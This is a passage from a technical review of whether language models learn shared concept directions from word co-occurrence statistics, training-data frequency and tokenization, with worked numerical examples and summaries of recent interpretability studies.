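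Comparisons between text and images partly avoid this problem, since some vision models are trained only on pictures. Language models align with these models more than chance would predict, but the overlap is small. Bangachev and colleagues note that masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in missing parts of pictures, align surprisingly poorly with other models, though using sparse features largely removes that gap. CLIP, the vision model whose training includes captions, aligns best with language models, and fine-tuning it to classify images lowers the alignment. Training on human descriptions therefore seems to explain part, but not all, of the agreement between vision and language models.

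## Word statistics as the source of concept directions

Models trained on similar text learn from similar co-occurrence statistics, the counts of how often pairs of words appear near each other. The directions they share may summarize only these counts. In English text, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" appears more often near "August", and a program could put the months in order from a table of such counts alone. If concept directions are compressed versions of that table, then models share them because their training texts have similar statistics, and we can't yet conclude anything about variables in the world.

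The idea is much older than language models. In 1957 the linguist J. R. Firth wrote that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Researchers can now calculate from the counts which shapes the vectors should form, and then look for those shapes in large models.

### From counts to vectors

Word-embedding methods such as word2vec give each word one fixed vector, whatever the context, and learn only from pairs of nearby words. To explain the vectors they produce, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from a normalized co-occurrence matrix, a table with one row and one column for every word:

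M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur within 16 words of each other, with closer pairs counting for more. P(i)P(j) is what that probability would be if the two words occurred independently. The entry of M is 0 for a pair that co-occurs at the chance rate and 0.67 for a pair that co-occurs twice as often. For the second pair, this is close to the pointwise mutual information, log(P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))), which is 0.69. But the entries of M stay between −2 and 2, while the pointwise mutual information of a pair that never co-occurs is minus infinity.

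Training word2vec roughly amounts to choosing word vectors whose dot products match the entries of this table. Vectors with a few hundred dimensions can't match every entry for 25,000 words, and the best approximation uses the table's leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by the table only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. One can think of each eigenvector as a pattern across the vocabulary, and of its eigenvalue as the pattern's importance in the table. A model with d dimensions keeps the d most important patterns, and each dimension of its word vectors is one of these patterns multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

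Four words are enough to show how a shape arises. Suppose the table's entry is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighboring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. The row for winter is then (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5), and the table has four patterns:

| Pattern (winter, spring, summer, autumn) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 |

The first pattern is the same for every season, so it doesn't distinguish them, and the last has an eigenvalue of 0, so it contributes nothing. The two patterns with an eigenvalue of 1, scaled to length one, give winter the coordinates (0.71, 0), spring (0, 0.71), summer (−0.71, 0) and autumn (0, −0.71). These points are the corners of a square, in calendar order, because each entry in the table depends only on how far apart two seasons are.

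### Months, years and places

In English Wikipedia, how often two months co-occur depends almost entirely on the number of months between them, a property Karkada and colleagues call translation symmetry. They prove that under this symmetry, the patterns in co-occurrence are waves that run around the year. The slowest two waves complete one cycle a year and place the months on a circle, and faster waves bend the circle into a saddle. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. Places vary in two dimensions, and their leading patterns change slowly across the map.

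The theory also explains why a linear probe can read a date from a curved arrangement. The probe can combine the waves into an approximately straight line, and each additional wave improves the approximation. For a probe that uses r dimensions, the squared error shrinks roughly as 1/r for dates and 1/√r for places. Finding a direction for "later" in a model therefore doesn't imply that the model stores years along a line.

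All these shapes appeared in word embeddings that Karkada and colleagues built from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. Google's language model Gemma 2 2B also showed them, with months forming a circle and years forming an open curve. The 48 contiguous US states formed similar map-like patterns in word embeddings, in Gemma and in a text-embedding model, after the researchers excluded one Gemma pattern that reflected tokenization. The match with large models is impressive, but it consists mostly of similar shapes in plots. Even for word embeddings, the theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute size.

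Two departures from the theory are informative. The word embedding of "May", which is also a verb, sits off the circle of months. Given the prompt "The month of the year is May", Gemma brings the representation back to the circle as it processes the text, which no method with a single vector per word could do. The timeline of years also has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. The word vectors there reflect how much people write about those years rather than the even spacing of the calendar.

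The counts alone also don't determine a perfect circle. Many embedding methods learn one vector for a word and another for its role as context, and the counts then determine the word vectors only up to an invertible linear map, which can stretch a circle into an ellipse. Linear identifiability allows the same freedom between models with identical predictions. Karkada and colleagues obtain the circle by assuming a particular random starting point for training.

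### Analogies and hierarchies

Many of the concepts in Park and colleagues' experiments, such as singular and plural, have two values instead of a continuous range. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, treat each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes and assume that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. Independent effects multiply the ratio P(i, j)/P(i)P(j), so they add up in its logarithm. With two attributes, royal and female, each equal to 1 or −1, the logarithm might be, apart from a constant,

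0.25 × royal(i) × royal(j) + 0.16 × female(i) × female(j)

Vectors with the entries 0.5 × royal and 0.4 × female have exactly these dot products. "King" is (0.5, −0.4), "queen" is (0.5, 0.4), "man" is (−0.5, −0.4) and "woman" is (−0.5, 0.4). "Queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" both equal (0, 0.8), so the analogy holds exactly and gender has a concept direction.

Real attributes are at best weakly correlated, and most combinations of attributes have no word. The result holds despite both problems. In simulations, analogies still held when Korchinski and colleagues added noise to the table and kept only 15% of the words, which removed about 98% of the entries. On Wikipedia counts, vectors fitted to the logarithm of the ratio solved a standard set of analogies better than vectors fitted to the ratio, as the model predicts.

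A third kind of concept belongs to a hierarchy, as when an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, use WordNet, a database that links each noun to more general nouns, and find that words separated by fewer links co-occur more often. They prove that if co-occurrence falls steadily as the number of links grows, the leading patterns separate the broad branches first and then the finer ones. In a small tree of organisms, one pattern separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The unembeddings of Gemma 2B showed this order far more clearly than the same vectors with shuffled labels.

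Earlier work found that, in language models, the vector from "animal" to "bird" is nearly perpendicular to the vector for "animal". Vectors calculated from co-occurrence alone have nearly the same right angles. One explanation for the angles is that a model needs to change the kind of animal without changing whether it is an animal. Nava and Wyart conclude from the co-occurrence result that the angles may be useful for this without having arisen for that reason.

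Together, the three theories account for a large part of the known geometry using only pairwise counts. They prove that these counts are sufficient in simple models, but not that they cause the geometry in a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. Nava and Wyart acknowledge that extending the theory to how transformers train is still an open problem.

### The deletion experiment

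Karkada and colleagues found that the months still form a circle after the co-occurrences between months are removed, which should have destroyed the circle if those co-occurrences were its source. They describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they actually edited the co-occurrence table, setting all 144 month–month entries to 0, the value for words that co-occur as often as expected by chance. Deleting the sentences would have a somewhat different effect, because two words that never co-occur have an entry of −2, and the deletion would also remove other word pairs. In 2020, Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues did remove word pairs from a corpus, and analogies such as king and queen persisted.

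The edited table covered 25,000 words, and the embeddings had 1,000 dimensions. The months (excluding "May") still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the entries that the researchers had erased.

This is because time of year affects many other words. "Ski" co-occurs with winter months and "beach" with summer months, and these associations are enough to place the months relative to one another. In the seasons example, suppose each season has ten more words that behave in the table exactly like its name, and the 16 entries among the four names are set to 0. The three leading patterns of the 44-word table still place the names on a square. Neighboring seasons now have a similarity of 0.42, down from 0.5 before the deletion, and opposite seasons still have 0. The similarity between neighbors is only 0.22 with one added word per season, and 0.49 with a hundred.

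The effect depends on using a moderate number of dimensions, because rebuilding the table from all its patterns would bring the zeros back. A vector with few dimensions keeps the general rule but cannot also encode the exception. Karkada and colleagues prove that when there are many seasonal words, the leading eigenvalues grow with the number of those words, while the damage from deleting a fixed set of entries does not.

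They also tested the explanation directly by keeping only the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words in the table, with the month–month entries still at 0. The circle reappeared. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order. The error fell as they added words to the table, and it fell faster with seasonal words than with random ones.

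#### Why both sides can cite it

A defender of the word-statistics account can point out that the experiment uses only word counts. The deletion affected 144 of 625 million entries and left the seasonality of every other word in place. The experiment refutes only a narrow version of the objection, that the arrangement of a set of words comes from those words' co-occurrences with one another.

A believer in natural abstractions can reply that the counts have this structure because one hidden variable, the time of year, influences how often thousands of words appear. Many different subsets of those words are each enough to estimate the time of year, which resembles the redundancy condition for natural latents. "Ski" and "beach" differ in their seasons because of the weather, not English grammar. On this view, the model learns a fact about the world through word statistics.

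The second reading is right about seasons, but the deletion experiment doesn't establish it, because variables set by linguistic convention pass the same test. Korchinski and colleagues removed the co-occurrences of all the pairs in each family of analogies, including grammatical ones such as adjectives and their superlatives, and accuracy hardly changed. This result shows that a variable affects co-occurrences across the vocabulary, which is also true of the distinction between "easy" and "easiest", a feature of English.

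The seasonal words that appear with each month also depend on which part of the world the text is about. December goes with "ski" in a corpus that is mostly about the northern hemisphere, but it would go with "beach" in text about Australia. The months would presumably keep their order around the circle in either case, so that order is a better candidate for a natural abstraction than any particular association that reveals it.

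### Frequency and the quality of directions

Word statistics might also determine which concepts get a direction. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 factual relations, such as a country's capital or a person's mother. They used OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters. The training text of both is public, so the researchers could count how often each subject and object appeared together.

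For each relation, they estimated a linear map from the model's internal vector for a subject ("Miles Davis") to the vector that produces the object ("trumpet"). The method resembles relational linearity, except that it starts from a middle layer. They tested each map by using it to edit the subject's vector so that the model should give another subject's answer, such as "guitar". The success rate, which they call causality, correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and objects co-occurred. The correlations with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) and the object alone (0.59) were lower.

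Average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations whose subjects and objects co-occurred more than about 1,000 times in the training text of OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. These thresholds held throughout training, even for a version of OLMo trained on only 41 billion of its two trillion tokens. Some rarer relations also had good linear maps, so reaching the threshold is not necessary. Larger models appeared to need fewer co-occurrences, but this is uncertain because only three models were compared.

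The relationship is regular enough to predict how often a term occurs in a model's training text from how well the linear maps work. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression to do this on one model, then applied it to the other without using that model's counts. The table gives the share of predictions within a factor of ten of the true count.

| Features used for prediction | Object, tested on GPT-J | Object, tested on OLMo | Pair, tested on GPT-J | Pair, tested on OLMo |
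|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of linear map | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Model's probability for the answer | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| None (always guess the average) | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

The first column is good evidence that the quality of a direction carries information about training text, in a form that transfers between models. The other columns are weaker evidence, and the predictions in the last are no better than guessing the average. Individual predictions can also be far off. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the regression predicted 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

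#### Whether rare concepts are missing or only messy

A low score for a linear map could mean that the model lacks the relation or that it represents the relation in a way a linear map doesn't capture consistently. The relation between stars and constellations suggests the second explanation. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average in the training text. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when given examples, but the linear map's causality score was only 44%.

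Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, offer a more specific account. In OLMo-3-7B, a linear map reproduced the model's answer for 87.5% of countries' capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They measured how highly the answer ranked among the model's possible outputs after the subject and the neutral words "is known for", with no relation mentioned. Across 28 relations, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with how well the linear map worked. How common the answer word was in general did not predict how well the map worked.

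A relation seems to be linear when its answer is among the things most readily associated with the subject. When the model wrote freely about a city, it mentioned the country 96% of the time, but when it wrote about a person, it mentioned the father only 11% of the time. This is compatible with Merullo and colleagues' result, because how often an answer word appears is different from how often it appears with the subject, and frequent pairing may be what makes an answer prominent. Neither study varied the frequencies experimentally, so the causal order remains uncertain.

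For single facts, frequency may matter more. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) examined models that continue training on new documents and found that an entity's frequency best predicted whether a model ever learned updated facts about it. Some rare entities were never learned by any model.

Frequency thus appears to mainly affect how cleanly a model learns a general relation, and sometimes whether it learns a particular fact at all. This weakens the inference from clean directions to natural abstractions. Concepts with clean directions in many models have them partly because people write about them often. A missing clean direction is also poor evidence that a concept is unnatural, since people may not write about it much.

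Grammatical relations have a further advantage. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, found near-perfect linearity for inflections and derived words, and much larger errors for relations of meaning and general knowledge. The errors were largest where one word has many correct partners, which a single linear map handles badly however common the words are. Relations were also generally more linear in two language models than in GloVe, which learns directly from co-occurrence counts. The directions may originate in these counts, but language models appear to make the relations more linear.

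### How much a language model adds

The best-known evidence that language models represent the world comes from Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who showed in 2024 that linear probes on Llama-2 can predict the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the probes on the same names with static vectors, which are the same in every context. Some were averages of the vectors for the words in a name, and others came from Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own vector. R² is the share of the variation that a probe explains.

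| Vectors | Latitude / longitude, R² | Median error | Year of death, R² | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Static vectors account for most of what probes find, and for dates the article vectors do nearly as well as Llama-2. The comparison somewhat favors the article vectors, because each is already matched to the right person or place, while a language model has to work that out from the name. Still, it shows that a high R² is much easier to reach than it looks. Guessing the average position of a place's country would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, so a probe can do very well by sorting places into countries.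 Within countries, Llama-2's predictions had a correlation of only 0.36 with true latitude, though this is clearly better than GloVe's 0.07.

Barenholtz also looked for the words that a probe on static vectors might rely on. The vectors for eastern places were closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the vectors for western places were closer to those for the names of American universities. Part of what looks like a direction for longitude therefore reflects which countries use British spelling.

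*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) interprets similar findings as evidence that embeddings contain grounded information about the real world. The disagreement is partly about terminology. The vectors contain information about where places are, or the probes would fail. Barenholtz argues that successful probing can't show whether the model organizes that information as a map or as a set of associations, but he does not claim that language models lack a map.

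Other evidence indicates that pairwise word counts describe a model well early in training, but later describe only its average behavior. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) replaces each component of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between positions in a text, with its average behavior over a corpus. Early in the training of three Pythia models, this replacement did not affect how well they predicted text. It began to affect their predictions at about the time when the models started to pick up and continue patterns from the text in front of them. Average attention also predicted how word vectors change from layer to layer better than co-occurrence did.

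Fully trained models also use the geometry. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) moved a model's internal vectors gradually along the curves for concepts such as color and temperature, and the model's answers changed smoothly to match. So the curves are not unused by-products of the counts. But a model could use them whatever their origin, so the result doesn't settle where they come from.

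### Tests that would separate the two readings

A model can learn about the world by learning word statistics. Nearby cities co-occur in text because they share rivers, railways and governments, so a model that learns the co-occurrence counts learns something true about where the cities are. Whenever what people write tracks the facts, the hypothesis that a model learns statistics instead of the world makes the same predictions as the hypothesis that it learns about the world through statistics. Only cases where the text and the facts differ can distinguish the two hypotheses.

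One such test fits a probe to four continents and checks whether it can locate places on the fifth, as it might if the model has a map. Barenholtz tried this, and every kind of vector did worse than guessing the average position. When he withheld whole periods of history instead, Llama-2 and Pythia did slightly better than guessing (R² of 0.19 and 0.11), while GloVe and word2vec did slightly worse. This is modest evidence that language models represent a timeline to some extent, beyond word associations. The failure on continents is weaker evidence against a map than it seems. Karkada and colleagues' theory implies that places lie on a curved sheet, and a linear probe fitted to one part of such a sheet will go wrong elsewhere even if the sheet is an accurate map.

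A second approach uses cases where word frequency and the facts favor different answers. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) considers questions about which of two entities has more of some attribute, such as which of two countries has more people. Its hypothesis is that a model may favor the entity that appears more often in the training text, whatever the true values. Since a few countries dominate the text and most are rare, the more frequently mentioned country is the wrong answer for many pairs. A model's answers on those pairs show whether it relies on frequency or has extracted the attribute from the text in some other way.

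Barenholtz suggests a related test for directions, using items whose described location or date conflicts with their names. A passage could introduce an invented town with a Russian name and locate it only by distances and compass bearings from places in Texas. Averaged word vectors ignore word order, so they don't distinguish a town north of Dallas from one south of it. If the model's vector for the town moved to the correct position along the latitude and longitude directions, word associations would be a poor explanation.

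Karkada and colleagues edited a table used for word embeddings. Their deletion experiment could be extended by training a language model on text that lacks the seasonal associations of all words, not only those between months. Under their theory, the circle should then vanish from the word embeddings, but a language model might still recover it from sentences such as "March comes after February", which state the order directly. If it did, the circle would depend on facts about the calendar stated in the text as well as on which words occur together.

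## How tokenization shapes the directions that can be compared

Explanations based on co-occurrence usually count words, but language models learn from tokens. Developers fix a model's token vocabulary before training. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues, 2024) argues that tokens act as semantic primitives, the basic pieces from which a model builds meaning, and that a vocabulary can pass on biases from the text used to build it. If two models share a vocabulary, some of the structure they have in common may come from it.

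### Building a vocabulary before training

A tokenizer consists of a vocabulary of strings and a rule for dividing any text into them. One common way to build the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring pair in a sample of text into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

Suppose a sample contains "dog" six times and "dogs" once. Two merges produce the token "dog", so the tokenizer splits "dogs" into "dog" and "s". Another sample contains "eggs" five times, "legs" four times and "dogs" twice. The first merge produces "gs" and the second joins letters in "eggs", so after two merges "dogs" is split into "d", "o" and "gs". If "dogs" is frequent enough, further merges make it a single token. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TokSuite* that a model that reads "dog"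 and "s" can reuse what it has learned about "dog" but must combine it with the plural ending, while a single token for "dogs" represents both with one vector.

Real tokenizers also split the same text differently. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of a spacing error that turns the Turkish "gün sayısı" ("day count") into "güns ayısı". The tokenizer of mBERT, a multilingual model from Google, splits "güns" into "gün" and "s", while Llama-3.2's splits it into "gü" and "ns".

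But many models' vocabularies are not independent, because developers often reuse an existing tokenizer. Meta's OPT models use GPT-2's tokenizer, and the Pythia models use GPT-NeoX-20B's. According to *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026), StableLM-2 keeps all 100,256 base tokens of GPT-4's tokenizer, with the same numbering. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) found that the vocabularies of different tokenizer families often overlap by more than 60%. So when models from different companies agree, a shared tokenizer could be the reason.

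### Theorems for a single vocabulary

The all-or-none theorem covers only models with the same token vocabulary. Marconato and colleagues conjecture that a similar equivalence might hold for the tokens that two different vocabularies share, under suitable conditions on the next-token probabilities. They do not prove this or specify the conditions.

Some conditions are necessary, because two models can give every text the same probability and still assign different probabilities to a token they share. Suppose the next word is "dog" with probability 0.2, "dogs" with probability 0.2 and "cat" with probability 0.1, and that "cats" is a single token in both vocabularies. If "dogs" is also a single token, "dog" is twice as likely as "cat" to be the next token. If the vocabulary instead splits "dogs" into "dog" and "s", the token "dog" also begins the plural, so it is four times as likely as "cat".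 The log-ratio between the two tokens therefore differs between the models, and these log-ratios determine the geometry.

A concept pair can also disappear altogether. Suppose vocabulary A has single tokens for "easy", "easier" and "easiest", while vocabulary B has "easy" but divides the other two into "eas" + "ier" and "eas" + "iest". Two models, one for each vocabulary, agree on the probabilities of all three words in two contexts:

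| | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "easy" | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Probability of "easier" | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Probability of "easiest" | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Model A, odds of "easiest" to "easy" | 6 | 0.25 |
| Model B, odds of "eas" to "easy" | 8 | 1.25 |

Model A has an unembedding difference between "easiest" and "easy", but model B doesn't, because it has no unembedding for "easiest". The closest substitute, g("eas") − g("easy"), contrasts "easy" with both longer forms. Its log-odds in the two contexts are 2.08 and 0.22, which are not proportional to model A's 1.79 and −1.39. Model B's probability of "easiest" is the probability of "eas" times the probability of "iest" after "eas". The second factor depends on a new embedding that the model computes after reading "eas", so the first embedding need not have a fixed direction that compares "easiest" with "easy".

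Tokenization also affects which concepts researchers can test, as it did with Park and colleagues' superlatives. BPE gives single tokens mostly to frequent strings, so tests limited to single-token words favor common words, which may well have cleaner directions than rare ones.

### Changing only the tokenizer

Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models with different tokenizers but the same architecture, mixture of text in five languages, and number of training steps. The vocabularies ranged from 259 tokens, for a tokenizer that reads single bytes, to more than 256,000. Each model had about a billion parameters, not counting its token vectors. A token that appeared in several vocabularies started training with the same vector in each of those models.

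The researchers asked the models easy multiple-choice questions, then asked altered versions with changes such as typing errors, missing accents and unusual character styles. On average, accuracy fell by 17% in relative terms with a tokenizer called TokenMonster and by 22% to 27% with the other 13. The loss persisted in larger models. With the Llama-3.2 tokenizer, it was 26% at both 300 million and one billion parameters, and 22% at seven billion. This is good evidence that tokenizers affect behavior, but the experiment did not measure concept directions.

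Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, show that a tokenizer contains statistical structure that makes a model favor common text even before training. They consider an untrained model that gives each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. If "dogs" is one of those tokens, its probability is 1 in 32,000. If "gdso" takes four tokens, its probability is only about 1 in 10¹⁸.

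Schaeffer and Koyejo measure this effect in bits per byte, the number of bits needed to encode a text divided by its length in bytes. Untrained models with BPE tokenizers scored lowest on English web text with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, on Hindi with 504, and on Russian with 117,000. By contrast, a tokenizer that cuts text into fixed-length blocks, and so learns nothing from a sample, always gives 8 bits per byte.

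This study did not measure concept directions either. An untrained model of this kind cannot have such directions in its predictions, because the log-ratio of any two tokens' probabilities is zero in every context. The structure is in how the vocabulary divides text, and training has to build directions from those pieces.

Schaeffer and Koyejo also analyzed 49 trained models, including those of Altıntaş and colleagues. They split the number of bits needed to encode a correct answer into the bits needed to give any of the listed options and the bits needed to pick the right one among them. In all 16 combinations of model collection, benchmark and scoring method, the first part accounted for more of the difference between tokenizers. This is mildly encouraging for shared directions, which depend on the relative probabilities of alternatives. However, all the models performed at chance when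 answering with an option's letter, so half of the combinations provide little evidence about the models' knowledge.

#### When the tokenizer decides whether a probe works

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers from scratch on addition problems with numbers of up to six digits. One tokenizer grouped digits in threes, so a six-digit number took two tokens, and the other gave most numbers a single token. Linear probes on the number vectors recovered a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 only with the tokenizer that grouped digits in threes.

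The difference comes from the subproblems the tokens create. A model that adds in groups of three digits must produce the last three digits of a sum and carry the rest, so 700 plus 500 gives 200 in the last group. That group is the remainder when the sum is divided by 1,000, and 1,000 is divisible by 2, 5 and 10. When each number is a single token, the task doesn't require the model to compute remainders.

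This is the clearest support for the objection, because the arithmetic stayed the same and only the tokenizer changed. But these models were trained only on addition. In eight models trained on ordinary text, with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, the same probes worked almost perfectly on single-token numbers. Training on text evidently leads models to learn remainders for other reasons, so the tokenizer does not necessarily affect concepts as strongly in ordinary language models.

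Training runs that share a tokenizer can agree partly because of it. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) mapped tokens by how changes to a small language model's attention heads affected their prediction. Tokens for spaces formed a distinct group, and the overall map looked very similar in four models with different random starts. Wang and colleagues attribute the importance of spaces partly to the tokenizer, which often left them as separate tokens. All four models used that tokenizer, so their agreement doesn't show how much of the map is due to the tokenizer and how much to the text.

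### Concept directions in byte-level models

A model that reads single bytes has no word tokens, so it is a useful test of whether concept directions need them. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. One unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified movie reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all the units. When the researchers fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the network wrote mostly reviews with the matching sentiment.

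A single unit is a direction along one axis of the vector space, so this result shows linear representation in both the measurement and intervention senses. It is strong evidence that a model can develop a concept direction without word-like tokens, but it covers only one concept, in a type of text where that concept is unusually important.

Sentiment also has a direction in models with larger tokens. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) used 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives to find one in a transformer, and several estimation methods gave nearly the same direction. The two studies used different architectures and training texts. They show that sentiment can have a direction under either kind of tokenization, but not that a linear map fitted on other concepts would take one model's sentiment direction to the other's.

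The identifiability theorems are of little use for byte-level models. A vocabulary of 256 bytes has at most 255 independent differences between unembedding vectors, so a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries cannot meet the diversity condition. Its next-byte probabilities determine at most 255 dimensions of its representations, and a direction for sentiment could lie partly outside them.

*Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) looked for representations of words in a transformer that predicts characters. The researchers gave it single words followed by a space and checked whether words that people judge similar had similar vectors. They did not test concept directions or expect competitive scores. They suspected that earlier layers learn general features of language while the last layers specialize in predicting the next character. If so, word-level concepts in such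 a model are mostly in layers that the theorems do not cover.

### Whole words in the middle layers

Defenders of shared directions can reply that tokens are only a model's input and output. Llama-2-7B's tokenizer divides "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. But *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) found that in the early layers of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, the vector at a word's last token loses information about the individual tokens. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that models combine a word's pieces into a representation of the whole word, mainly in the early to middle layers. They did so even when the researchers artificially split ordinary single-token words. This is good evidence that a concept can survive a change in how the tokenizer divides a word, although the researchers' method never recovered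 23% of the multi-token words.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) extends the reply with results from 25 transformers. It uses classifiers to predict a word's identity and inflection from the vector at the word's last token, and concludes that transformers converge on robust representations of these properties. But a successful classifier in each model does not show that the models share a direction, or even that a single model has a stable direction.

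Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the difference in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*. They collected pairs of pleased and annoyed messages about the same topics in English, Hausa and Yoruba. In each of four models, they estimated a sentiment direction from each half of the topics and calculated the cosine similarity between the two directions. The table gives the ranges of this similarity across models for vectors taken at the last token.

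| Language | Tokens per word | Similarity between halves |
|---|---|---|
| English | about 1.14 | 0.74–0.87 |
| Hausa | 1.78–2.03 | 0.59–0.76 |
| Yoruba | 2.57–2.95 | 0.10–0.40 |

Probes still predicted sentiment better than chance in every language. In the model with the lowest similarity for Yoruba, 0.10, a probe at the same layer was right 62.5% of the time. The ranking of the languages fits the tokenization objection, but Said and colleagues warn that it does not show that tokenization is the cause. The comparison covers only three languages, which also differ in grammar and in how much of their text the models were trained on.

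Fu and colleagues' results on longer numbers support the reply less than they seem to. In the middle layers of seven models, probes at a number's last token recovered its remainder after division by 10 almost perfectly, even when the number took two or three tokens. But that remainder is just the last digit, which the last token already contains. The probes did no better than chance on the remainder after division by 7, which depends on the whole number.

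The objection is therefore serious for comparisons based on differences between single output tokens, which include most of the evidence on plurals, tenses and superlatives. Another model's vocabulary may lack those tokens, and no theorem yet connects the two models in that case. Directions for sentiment, or for properties of whole words in the middle layers, are less affected because they can form from different tokens. But the identifiability theorems do not cover the middle layers, so the claim that models share these directions rests entirely on measurements.

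Researchers could use the 14 models of Altıntaş and colleagues to test directly whether linear maps fitted on other concepts carry a concept's middle-layer direction from one model to another. They would need to repeat the test on models with independent random initializations, because the shared initial vectors could themselves make the models more alike.

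## Models trained on different languages and different kinds of data

Step 5 of the argument is that predictors trained on other data would learn the same variables. The identifiability theorems can't support this step, because they apply only to pairs of models that predict the same distribution. They cover two models of English Wikipedia, or two models of French newspapers, but not one of each.

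### Two corpora about the same people

Suppose two corpora both contain the contexts "The army cheered the" and "The dressmaker measured the". The table gives the log-odds of two word pairs.

| | After "cheered the" | After "measured the" |
|---|---|---|
| "man" to "woman", both corpora | 2 | −2 |
| "king" to "queen", corpus A | 1 | −1 |
| "king" to "queen", corpus B | 1 | 0.5 |

In corpus A, the log-odds of "king" versus "queen" are half those of "man" versus "woman" in both contexts. Every model that reproduces corpus A exactly and meets the diversity condition therefore has parallel unembedding differences for the two pairs. In corpus B, the ratio of these log-odds is 0.5 in the first context and −0.25 in the second, so no model that reproduces corpus B exactly has parallel differences.

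A difference in style is enough to break the parallel, even if both corpora describe the same people. The writers of corpus B may call a queen by her name when they write about life at court, which makes the word "queen" rare there. After "The dressmaker measured the", "queen" is 2.7 times as likely as "king" in corpus A, while "king" is 1.6 times as likely as "queen" in corpus B.

The theorems also don't predict that models trained on different corpora will learn different directions. Such models may well share directions, but something other than equal distributions must explain the agreement, such as a common subject matter. Such agreement is therefore better evidence for natural abstractions than agreement between models trained on much the same text. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents doesn't explain agreement across different data, since it assumes that both agents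 assign the same probabilities to the observables.

### Theory for slightly different data

Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, relaxes the assumption of equal distributions. A transducer is a machine with hidden states. At each step it receives an action, then gives an output and moves to a new state according to fixed probabilities. Its interface is the probability of each output sequence given each action sequence. The interface corresponds to a data distribution, and the hidden states to a model's representation. Cifuentes assumes that neural networks contain something like a transducer as their model of the world, and asks whether two learners with slightly different interfaces must have similar hidden states.

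A homomorphism is a map from the states of one transducer to the states of another that preserves the probabilities of the next output and the next state. For example, one transducer might alternate between 0 and 1 using two states, while another does the same with four. Mapping the four states onto the two in pairs preserves these probabilities, so the map is a homomorphism. An approximate homomorphism allows each step's probabilities to differ by up to ε in total variation distance.

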